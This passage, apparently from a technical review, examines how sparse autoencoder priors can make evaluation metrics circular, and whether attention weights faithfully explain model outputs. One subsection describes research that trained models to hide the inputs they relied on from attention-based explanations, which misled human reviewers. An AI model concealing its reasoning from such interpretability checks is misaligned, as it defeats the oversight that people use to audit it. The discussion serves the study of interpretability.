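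In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested how well the size of an error predicts its effect. They pushed activations of the language model GPT-2 in random directions and recorded the change in the model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The size of a push correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The gradient was generally a better predictor, especially for small pushes and in later layers.

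An SAE has priors even if it borrows no structure from the model it explains. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's design limits the shapes of concept an SAE can detect. In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative values to zero, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents small, medium and large quantities as activations of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction, a latent can fire on "large" alone or on both "medium" and "large", but not on "medium" alone.

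A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Each latent covers a wedge of directions, which suits concepts that differ in angle but not concepts that differ only in length. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input. If a concept varies in more than k independent ways, the SAE reconstructs it badly, and a simple yes-or-no concept gets more latents than it needs. Hindupur and colleagues found these failures in synthetic clusters, a small language model trained on formal languages, and the image model DINOv2. Their alternative, SpaDE, measures distances from learned prototypes and lets the number of active latents vary. It did better on both problems, though the researchers doubt that any one design is best for all data.

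A researcher who doesn't borrow a prior from the model still has to use default ones, which may suit the model less well. This is a good reason to take priors from gradients and outputs, but it doesn't settle how to score the result.

### Choosing latents by gradient

Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE, or g-SAE, is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing the k active latents:

K = TopK(z + β z ∘ |W_decᵀ ∇L|)

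Here z holds the latents' activations before selection, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the subject model's activation vector. Multiplying ∇L by W_decᵀ, the transposed matrix of dictionary directions, gives the slope of the loss along each latent's direction. ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and β sets the strength of the gradient term.

The first term, z, is larger for strongly active latents, as in an ordinary TopK SAE. The second is larger for latents whose removal would change the loss more, in either direction. If a latent has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.00005, removing it should change the loss by about 0.0001. With β at 100,000, the value used on GPT-2 small, its score is 2 × (1 + 5) = 12. A latent with an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.00001 scores 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, so the less active but more influential latent ranks higher. Average slopes in the g-SAE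 were between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so the gradient term is typically two to three times as large as the activation term.

Selected latents keep their ordinary activation, and the SAE still trains only on reconstruction error. But only selected latents contribute to the reconstruction and get updated, so training gradually shapes the dictionary around directions that the model's loss is sensitive to. When β was too large, both reconstruction and the effect on the model's loss got worse.

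A g-SAE also uses the gradient after training. To decide which latents are active, it needs a backward pass through the later layers and the token that actually comes next, since the loss depends on that token, whereas an ordinary SAE needs neither. Olmo and colleagues list the extra computation as a possible drawback. Because the gradient is computed afresh on every new text, held-out data cannot separate the tool from its prior, as with attention.

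The metric closest to this prior is *loss added*, the relative increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3, loss added is 0.1. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs added slightly less loss than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. A rule that keeps the components to which the loss is most sensitive should keep loss added low even if those components are not the model's features. Loss added is therefore close to circular as evidence about features, though it is useful evidence that the reconstruction can stand in for the activation.

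At 32 active latents, 34% of the g-SAE's dictionary was dead, meaning inactive for five batches in a row, compared with 43% for TopK. The end-to-end SAE in the same comparison had only 29%, although Olmo and colleagues write that g-SAEs have fewer dead latents than other architectures. The improvement over TopK may not depend on what the gradient means. Multiplying each latent's score by a number that changes from token to token lets more latents become active, and random numbers might do the same.

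### Steering and Goodhart's law

The steering test is further from the prior. Olmo and colleagues took each latent's direction, found the tokens it points towards most in the model's output layer, added the direction to the activations, and measured how much probability those tokens gained. On average, the gain was more than five times as large for g-SAE latents as for TopK latents. Other tokens gained less with g-SAE latents than with TopK latents. The second result isn't fully independent of the first, because probabilities add up to 1 and a larger gain for the associated tokens leaves less for the others.

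The steering test and the selection rule still both depend on the model's output directions, so some of the fivefold gain could come from this overlap. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to a running total, so the gradient at layer 7 includes a direct contribution from the output layer. Leaving aside the final normalisation, this contribution is Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ) uⱼ, where uⱼ is the output direction of token j, pⱼ is the model's probability for that token, and yⱼ is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others. The rule therefore favours latents that lie along the output directions of likely tokens, and the test uses the same directions to pick the tokens it counts.

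The size of the push also makes the steering test less dependent on the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but one of the main steering comparisons used a push of length 50. This is a large move, since Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that two real activations at a nearby layer are on average about 82 apart. The gradient's prediction could easily have failed over that distance.

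Olmo and colleagues themselves raise the problem of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They suggest that if the g-SAE had this problem, its latents would have unnaturally strong effects. They compared 1,000 latents from each SAE on ten texts each and found that the strongest latents looked similar in the g-SAE and the TopK SAE. The averages differed because the g-SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect on their tokens.

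This is good evidence against unusually strong latents, but the average could also rise because more latents have an effect. If one latent in ten adds 0.10 to the probability of its tokens and the rest add nothing, the average is 0.01. A rule that raises the share to five in ten lifts the average to 0.05 without making any latent stronger. The rule would have filtered for influence, as intended, but the meanings of the remaining latents could be as muddled as before.

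Of these metrics, human judgement depends least on the gradient. Three raters, who did not know which SAE a latent came from, looked at examples that activated it and decided whether it had a single meaning. They rated g-SAE and TopK latents as about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly lower. The gradient still affects these ratings slightly, because it helps determine which tokens activate a latent and therefore which examples the raters see. The result supports Olmo and colleagues' claim that the g-SAE latents' extra influence came with no measurable loss of readability, but it does not suggest that using the gradient produced more meaningful latents.

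### Later uses of the gradient

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the gradient at a different stage, between rounds of training. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. After each round, the procedure multiplies each candidate latent's activation by the slope of the loss along its direction, takes a high quantile of this product over many tokens, and keeps the latents with the highest values as a core. It then copies the core's encoder directions into a new SAE, freezes them, and trains the rest from scratch.

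Only these frozen directions carry information from one round to the next, so the gradient is no longer needed to select latents on every token. But a latent that survives several rounds has passed the same gradient test each time with the same fixed encoder direction, so its survival is weaker evidence than finding the same latent in several independent runs.

*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) introduced a method that uses gradients to identify influential latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that a latent's correlation with a behaviour generally doesn't predict the effect of intervening on it. Among latents whose removal changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while linear probes did so in 17 to 35 per cent. Gradient scores also closely tracked the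 effects of steering in small steps.

Gradients are a good way to choose latents for intervention, but small-step steering and single-latent removal test almost the same thing that a gradient prior builds in. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an even closer match for a related quantity. It removed single latents from an SAE on Pythia-410M, a small language model, and measured the change in the whole output distribution. The predicted change was ½ Δhᵀ G Δh, where Δh is the change in the activation and G records how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in each direction. Over 303 removals, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.997. If an SAE's training had used G, a researcher would learn almost nothing new from a good score on this measure. The size of the latent's activation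 alone reached a correlation of 0.896, so the measure also favours SAEs that select latents by activation.

### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues' *end-to-end* SAE borrows directly from the model's output. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation and passes through the rest of the frozen model. The loss is a sparsity penalty plus the *KL divergence* between the original and new output probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the pure version, the loss has no term for reconstructing the activation.

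At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end SAE needed about 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary SAE with the same increase in loss. Since training minimised nearly the same quantity, Braun and colleagues also consider Goodhart's law, and their answer differs from Olmo and colleagues'. They argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise for performance directly. This is a fair defence of the training objective, but it doesn't make the resulting score a test of whether the model uses the latents.

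Two of the paper's checks suggest that the purely end-to-end SAE reaches the right output through different computations from the original model's. Activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, even though the outputs were about equally good. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which means that many dictionaries can produce the same output.

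Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for errors in all later layers. This version needed 36.8 active latents on average, kept later activations close to the originals and learned similar latents from different seeds. Because training penalized errors in later layers, small errors there are a weak test of the method. Agreement between seeds is a stronger test because no penalty encouraged it.

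Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents more directly, by adding their directions to activations in texts where the latents were not active. Latents from the pure end-to-end version affected the output least, and those from the version with the extra penalty did no better than those from an ordinary SAE. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end latents to affect the output most. They caution that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active latents may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more with the same number.

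Olmo and colleagues attribute to Lee and Heimersheim the hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs exploit the space outside typical activations. In their published explanation, Lee and Heimersheim instead argue that the latents' directions are spread more evenly over the whole space, and that evenly spread random directions affect the output less than directions resembling real activations do. Braun and colleagues' measurements of the later layers better support the worry about leaving the usual activation space.

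Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, separated near and far metrics more sharply. He trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This short step closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in loss, about as much as full end-to-end training does. A very low-rank adjustment to the SAE's weights alone captured more than half of that benefit. Much of the improvement on the near metric therefore seems to come from correcting a simple error, which does not require better features.

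On tests further from the training objective, fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than SAEs with a similar loss. One of these tests, RAVEL, checks whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it cannot shuffle activations from different texts. He also says that its latents may be more faithful to the model's computation but harder for current tests to interpret. If so, the SAEs that explain the model better would be getting lower scores on these tests. Showing this would take evidence other than the loss, because both kinds of SAE preserve it about equally well.

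### Directions tied to the data

Activations can supply a prior of their own. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wanted to fix the instability of ordinary SAEs, which can learn very different dictionaries when only the random seed changes. They write the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

where C holds 32,000 cluster centres computed from real activations. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every direction is a weighted average of cluster centres. Λ allows a small departure from that average.

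On DINOv2, this SAE explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5. Its directions were far closer to real data points, with a distance score of 0.060 against TopK's 0.551. This follows from constructing the directions as averages of data, which tend to lie near the data. Fel and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for this.

Stability, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs, rose from 0.542 to 0.927. This helps anyone who needs reproducible latents, but stability is also close to what the prior builds in. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one cluster centre and Λ starts at zero, so runs that share the same centres start from the same dictionary. If training left that dictionary unchanged, stability would be perfect whatever the directions meant.

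In a more informative test, Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with the directions that the model's own classifier uses for its classes, which had no part in training the SAE. For ResNet with the largest dictionary, alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.62. A class's average activation often points roughly the same way as the classifier's direction for that class, so the raw cluster centres might also score well and would make a useful baseline.

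They also built collages of four known objects and checked whether single latents detected each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed version, 0.81 for TopK and 0.77 for plain clustering, which suggests that cluster centres alone do not explain the gain. TopK's score is only slightly better than the 0.80 that a latent that never fires would get, since each collage contains only four of the 20 objects.

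A prior can also come from the latents' own activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the variance of these activations to weight the reconstruction loss towards latents expected to have a single meaning. The resulting SAEs scored higher when one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict where it would fire. The score doesn't measure variance, so the weighting didn't guarantee a higher score, but both the weighting and the score depend on when the latents are active.

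*Correlation priors* are assumptions about which latents are active together. Researchers have tested them on toy models, choosing the correlations between features themselves. If the data have a correlation of 0.8 and the prior assumes 0.8, better recovery shows that a correct prior helps, but not how to find a correct one for a real model. A prior that learns the correlations avoids this problem, but it can improve reconstruction just by letting more latents be active. Twelve active latents will usually reconstruct better than eight, so the comparison has to hold the number fixed. In a real model, researchers would have to estimate the correlations from activations, so a later finding that the latents form correlated blocks would be circular.

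### Groups from outside the model

A structured SAE can take its structure from outside the model it explains. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) studied CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. Ordinary SAEs trained on these vectors tend to learn separate latents for images and for text. To encourage shared latents, Kaushik and colleagues put each latent's activations on an image and on its caption in one group and applied the group lasso. The image-caption pairs come from a public data set, not from CLIP's attention, gradients or activations.

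With the penalty and random masking of latents during training, more latents responded to both images and text. The penalty is designed to produce this, so the increase mainly shows that training worked. Taking the groups from an external source does not remove the circularity, because the test and the prior both use that source.

Classifying new images is a more independent test because the images and labels are new, though the task still depends on matching images to text. Kaushik and colleagues picked the class name whose latent activations most resembled the image's. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 data set rose from 0.657 to 0.842, compared with 0.916 for CLIP itself. They make the suitably modest claim that this result measures how much of CLIP's alignment survives.

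In a parallel experiment on music, the sparse activations scored 0.354 at recognising instruments and the original vectors scored 0.339. The difference is small, but an explainer that outperforms its subject model may contain information from elsewhere, possibly from the training pairs.

Groups can also come from the designer. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the dictionary into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next, to stop specific features from absorbing broad ones. They take negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. But the unequal penalties might produce such correlations by themselves, so a test can be circular even when the prior does not come from the subject model. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this kind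 of problem by comparing a prior built from tasks with a copy whose rows are shuffled.

### Ranking priors and metrics by shared source

The table orders the main pairs from closest to most distant, by how easily the prior could raise the score even if the latents are not features the model uses. The order is a judgement, particularly in the middle. A more distant metric is also not necessarily relevant. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. Human ratings are nearly independent of the gradient, but they cannot replace an intervention when the claim is about what the model uses.

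| Prior | Metric | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (end-to-end SAE) | Increase in loss | Nearly the whole training objective |
| Errors in later layers (end-to-end SAE with extra penalty) | Closeness of later activations | The added part of the training objective |
| Cluster centres (Archetypal SAE) | Distance of directions from real data | The data points that form the directions |
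| Image and caption pairs | Number of latents active on both | The penalty rewards shared activity |
| Loss gradient (g-SAE) | Loss added | The same loss, including the actual next token |
| Cluster centres | Stability between runs | The centres and possibly the starting dictionary |
| Loss gradient | Steering towards associated tokens | The output directions of tokens, though the push is large |
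| Image and caption pairs | Classification of new images | The reward for matching images to text |
| Cluster centres | Alignment with classifier directions | Class averages in the activations |
| Output probabilities | RAVEL | The model's outputs, with facts chosen independently of training |
| Loss gradient | Human ratings | Only the choice of tokens on which a latent is active |
| Cluster centres | Detection of known objects in collages | The activations, but not the object labels |

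## Checking whether attention shows what it is taken to show

A borrowed signal can lead to wrong explanations even when the final score is unrelated to it, so researchers need to test the signal before using it. For attention, they can draw on a debate that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

### Three claims about attention

Researchers have tested different claims about attention, so their results look more contradictory than they are. The *causal claim* is that attention weights show which inputs caused an output. The *plausibility claim* is that the weights give one reasonable account of the output, though other accounts may be just as good. The *grouping claim* is that image patches that attend to each other belong to the same concept.

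The researcher in the film review example needs the causal claim because she wants to know which words the model relied on. S²AE's attention regions depend only on the grouping claim, which can be true even when the causal claim is false. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a cat on a lawn and asks about the weather. If the cat's patches attend mostly to each other, attention groups them correctly even though the cat has no bearing on the answer.

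### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the causal claim on text models. Most of their models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

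They first ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the other on *leave-one-out* importance, the change in the output when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means two rankings put about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.1.

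Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of 0.006.

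They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the same review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the classifier's score was still 0.01. For many other texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. The main exception was records of patients with diabetes, where the prediction probably depended on a few words and moving attention away from them changed it.

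Shuffling may have so little effect because the word vectors are alike. A recurrent network spreads information from each word to its neighbours before attention averages the vectors. Suppose two word vectors, reduced to single numbers, are 2.0 and 2.1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is 2.01, and with the weights swapped it is 2.09. If the vectors were 2 and 8 instead, the same swap would move the average from 2.6 to 7.4. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes LSTMs trained to keep their word vectors more distinct. Shuffling changed the output of these networks significantly, but on several data sets it made little difference to an ordinary LSTM. Whether the causal claim is true therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the attention layer.

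In a follow-up study of hospital notes, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) replaced the learned attention weights with word scores from a separate logistic regression. For predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days, an LSTM without attention had an AUC of 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Learned attention raised it to 0.71, and swapping in the regression's weights at test time lowered it only to 0.69, so the network needed a sensible weighting of the words but not the exact one it had learned.

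### Retraining the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these adversarial weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and adjusted them separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output number the same, and it was bound to find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

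Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all the attention weights at the same value. On news articles, F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights will have little effect if attention contributes little to a task, so they dropped both news data sets from the later tests. Attention was more useful on diabetes records, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It already varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial alternatives for those patients less striking.

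They then trained whole adversarial models to match the original model's predictions on every text while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. One model for IMDb had clearly different attention but an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. For the same change in output, however, these models could not move their attention nearly as far as the text-by-text search had. The causal claim holds up a little better under this stricter test, but a model can still make the same predictions with different attention.

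In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
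| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. This supports the plausibility claim, because the weights tend to fall on words that bear on the right answer. It supports the causal claim less strongly, since a word can be informative without the LSTM having relied on it. The bottom row even counts against the causal claim, because it indicates that a network can get the right answers while attending to unhelpful words. The adversarial LSTM for IMDb classified reviews about as well as the original, with an F1 of 0.905, but its weights worked worse than equal weights.

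Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a *faithful* one, meaning one that matches how the model reached that output. They acknowledged that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the attention weights cautious.

### Erasing attention and hiding it

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They took trained classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings in reviews, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed.

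Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases for the main type of model, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

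Gradients had an advantage here because they measure the effect of small changes to the same weights that the test removes. Even so, the attention ranking should not have done worse so often if it reflected causal importance well. In models with no mixing before attention, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, which again suggests that mixing is much of the problem.

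Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they used. They chose words that a model needed for its task and added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on those words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 0.7 when the words get half the attention and about 0.01 when they get 1 per cent.

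One task was to identify a person's gender from a short biography, using labels that came entirely from the pronouns. BERT, a transformer, scored 100 per cent. It gave the pronouns 80.8 per cent of its attention, averaged over heads, which are attention units that work in parallel within a layer. With the penalty, the pronouns got less than 0.001 per cent of the attention, but accuracy was still 99.9 per cent. BERT scored only 72.8 per cent without the pronouns, so the penalised model must have been using them.

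When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero, an LSTM still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly because it had moved information about the pronouns into neighbouring words. A simpler model that could not move information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that a tiny attention weight still had a large effect.

The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students examined an LSTM that used gender to tell surgeons from other physicians. When shown ordinary attention, they judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. When shown the manipulated attention, they judged that gender had influenced none, yet they rated the highlighting almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). An explanation can therefore be plausible and false, so showing that people find it plausible does not show that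 it identifies what caused the prediction. Ordinary training does not include this kind of penalty, so the experiment does not show that attention in ordinary models fails to reveal what they use.

### Agreement between two readings of one model

The debate began with correlations between attention and gradients, which are some of its weakest evidence. Both signals come from the same network, and neither is known to be right. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the other measures are not ground truth and that irrelevant words may have lowered the correlation (τ). Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a test of agreement assumes one of the two methods is nearly ideal. The same review cites work from 2021 that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, and it describes gradient-based image maps that hardly changed when researchers randomised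 the network's weights. A low τ therefore shows that attention and gradients measure different things, but not which is closer to the truth.

High agreement can be just as hard to interpret. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, τ on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Much of this rise follows from the arithmetic. They held attention fixed while computing the gradients, and in the simple encoder a word affects the output only through its own vector, multiplied by its attention weight. The gradient for word t is therefore

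gₜ = αₜ × sₜ

where αₜ is the attention weight and sₜ is the output's sensitivity to that word's vector. If two words have the same sensitivity and attention weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the first has twice the gradient. The two rankings share a factor, so they would tend to agree in almost any network of this design. A larger weight does increase a word's influence in such a network, but the architecture already guarantees that, and the correlation adds little.

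Interventions such as erasing attention weights or deleting words give better evidence, because the output may fail to change as predicted. But deleting a word produces a text unlike those the model was trained on, and if several words carry the same information, removing any one of them may have no effect.

### From one attention layer to many

Most of these experiments used a network with one attention layer directly before the prediction. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights for every text. A large weight in one head may affect the prediction a great deal or not at all, depending on what the later layers do with that head's output.

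Attention in a transformer also connects positions, not the original words or patches. After the first layer, the running total at each position, known as the *residual stream*, already contains information from other positions. If position A takes in information from B at the first layer and C attends to A at the second, C then holds information about B even if it gave B zero attention at both layers. The LSTM experiments showed that mixing information across positions before attention weakens the causal claim, and in a transformer this mixing precedes attention at every layer after the first. The correlations measured in 2019 can't serve as estimates for transformers, but the same interventions and baselines can be used.

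Two recent studies of language models provide evidence on the causal claim. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates why models often use a word after being told not to. In the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide one head that behaved differently. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. This comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer.

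Two models with almost the same loss can also have very different attention maps, and regions drawn from those maps could differ just as much. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained existing language models further to cut as many attention links as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, fewer than ten per head on a text of 64 tokens, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger model, kept 0.44 per cent. The extra training changed the models' weights, so the original models may have used the links that were removed.

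### Tokens that absorb attention

*Attention sinks* also complicate both grouping and explanation in transformers. These are a few tokens that receive much of the attention whatever their content. The heads pass on each token's *value* vector multiplied by its attention weight, and a sink's value vector is typically close to zero. A sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.04. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, which is five times as much even though its weight is an eighth of the sink's.

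Vision-language models have an attention sink in the text, and in some model families certain image tokens also act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a visual sink from models with full attention, the freed attention returned to the text sink instead of moving to the relevant part of the image. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. Any tool that uses the map, as S²AE does, could therefore give a different result for a model whose behaviour has hardly changed.

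A sink can badly distort a distance like S²AE's, because the formula rescales each patch's row to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one patch's two-way attention is 0.012 with another patch of the same object, 0.004 with a patch of a different object, and 0.002 with the least related patch. Without a sink, the rescaled distances to the first two are 0 and 0.8. If the row also contains a sink at 0.30, the distance to the sink is 0, and the other two become 0.966 and 0.993. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to less than 0.03. S²AE also shortens the distance between neighbours by 7 per cent, which in this row would outweigh the difference in attention.

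Such sinks are one possible cause of the stray patches that Liao and colleagues found in regions built from attention alone, but one would need to check whether S²AE's maps contain them. If sinks did cause the patches, adding spatial distance could have tidied the regions' outlines without correcting the attention signal.

Removing every sink is not a safe remedy either, because some sinks carry useful information. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) distinguishes sinks in the vision encoder, which processes the image first, from sinks in the language model, which runs next. The image tokens that later act as sinks in the language model are nearly the same for every image from the start, with a similarity above 0.95, so they can hold little information about any particular image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) presents evidence that the vision encoder's sinks carry coarse information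 about the whole scene. This information is useful to the model, but a token that summarises a scene is a poor guide to which patches form one object.

### Attention as a grouping signal

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the grouping claim so far, using eight pretrained vision transformers. The researchers compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs split between two objects of the same category, such as two zebras in one photograph. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a score based on distance alone reached an AUC of 0.79. The researchers then matched the pairs for distance and direction, which reduced that score to chance.

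Attention could still be used to tell the objects apart. For each model, Sabri and colleagues chose the best head on 102 labelled images and tested it on a second data set, COCO. Direct attention between patches had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.77, depending on the model, compared with only 0.56 to 0.61 for the similarity of the patches' activations. These results support the grouping claim, but in most models a few heads carried most of the signal. In a model trained with ordinary supervision, no head stood out.

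Sabri and colleagues also compared each patch's full *attention pattern*, its weights over the whole image, and this worked better than direct attention in nearly every model. They found that patches of one object tend to attend to the same places. Two patches of a bus, for example, may give each other no attention while both attend to the same area around its wheels. Liao and colleagues justify S²AE's regions by assuming that patches of one concept have similar attention patterns, but their distance formula adds up the attention that two patches give each other. The results from Sabri and colleagues support that assumption more than they support the formula.

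Sabri and colleagues also grouped the patches of 1,587 images using one head of the model DINOv2. They scored how well the groups matched outlines drawn by people, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping by attention patterns scored 0.649, and the same method applied to the model's final activations scored 0.289 in the main comparison. These scores cover only patches in labelled objects. In a related grouping, based on the part of each patch's query that determines what it attends to, the background broke into fragments and object boundaries were imperfect. S²AE's regions must also cover the background, and they come from the layers of a language model, which this study did not test.

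Even a perfect map of objects might be wrong for an SAE. The heads that separate one zebra from another do so through their attention weights, while their values mostly preserve the information that both are zebras. An SAE latent for "zebra" ought to fire on both animals. Suppose each zebra fills a region of four patches. S²AE's exclusive penalty is (2 + 2)² = 16 for one latent that covers both regions, but only 4 + 4 = 8 for two latents that cover one zebra each. The better attention separates individuals, the more this penalty discourages a latent for the category. Researchers who borrow attention regions therefore have to decide whether a "concept" is an individual or a kind of thing, because the same map can't serve both equally well.

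### What averaging discards

S²AE averages attention over all layers, which Liao and colleagues chose to make the clustering robust. Averaging can smooth out the oddities of a single layer, but it can also hide a signal that only a few heads carry. For example, a model might have 144 heads. In six of them, a patch gives an attention weight of 0.05 to each patch of its own object and 0.01 to each of the others. In the remaining 138, it gives 0.01 to every patch. The averages are 0.0117 for patches of the same object and 0.0100 for the others. Averaging has reduced a fivefold difference in the useful heads to 17 per cent, which attention sinks and other irrelevant variation could easily obscure.

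Attention patterns also differ by layer. *SAGE* (2026) compares attention maps in a vision-language model across different prompts about the same image. In the early and final layers, attention collapsed onto nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while in the middle layers it changed with the prompt. An average over all layers weights both kinds of layer equally. The average may still be a usable map of objects, since a good map could also stay the same across prompts. But a region that appears under every prompt may be a sink, so its stability doesn't show that it is an object.

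Smoothing can hide these faults from anyone who judges the regions by eye. Yao and colleagues, who adapted S²AE's regions for MOSAIC, used clustering constrained by which patches are connected. Such constraints favour compact regions, which look like objects even if attention contributes very little to them.

### A procedure for validating attention

A researcher who wants to use attention as a prior can check it first, with a modest set of labelled images or texts:

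1. Write down the claim that the prior needs. For a causal claim, erase the inputs with the most attention and compare the effect with erasing random inputs and inputs chosen by another method. Agreement with gradients is not enough. For a grouping claim, continue with the steps below.
2. Decide whether a group should be an individual object, a category or something else, and label a small sample accordingly.
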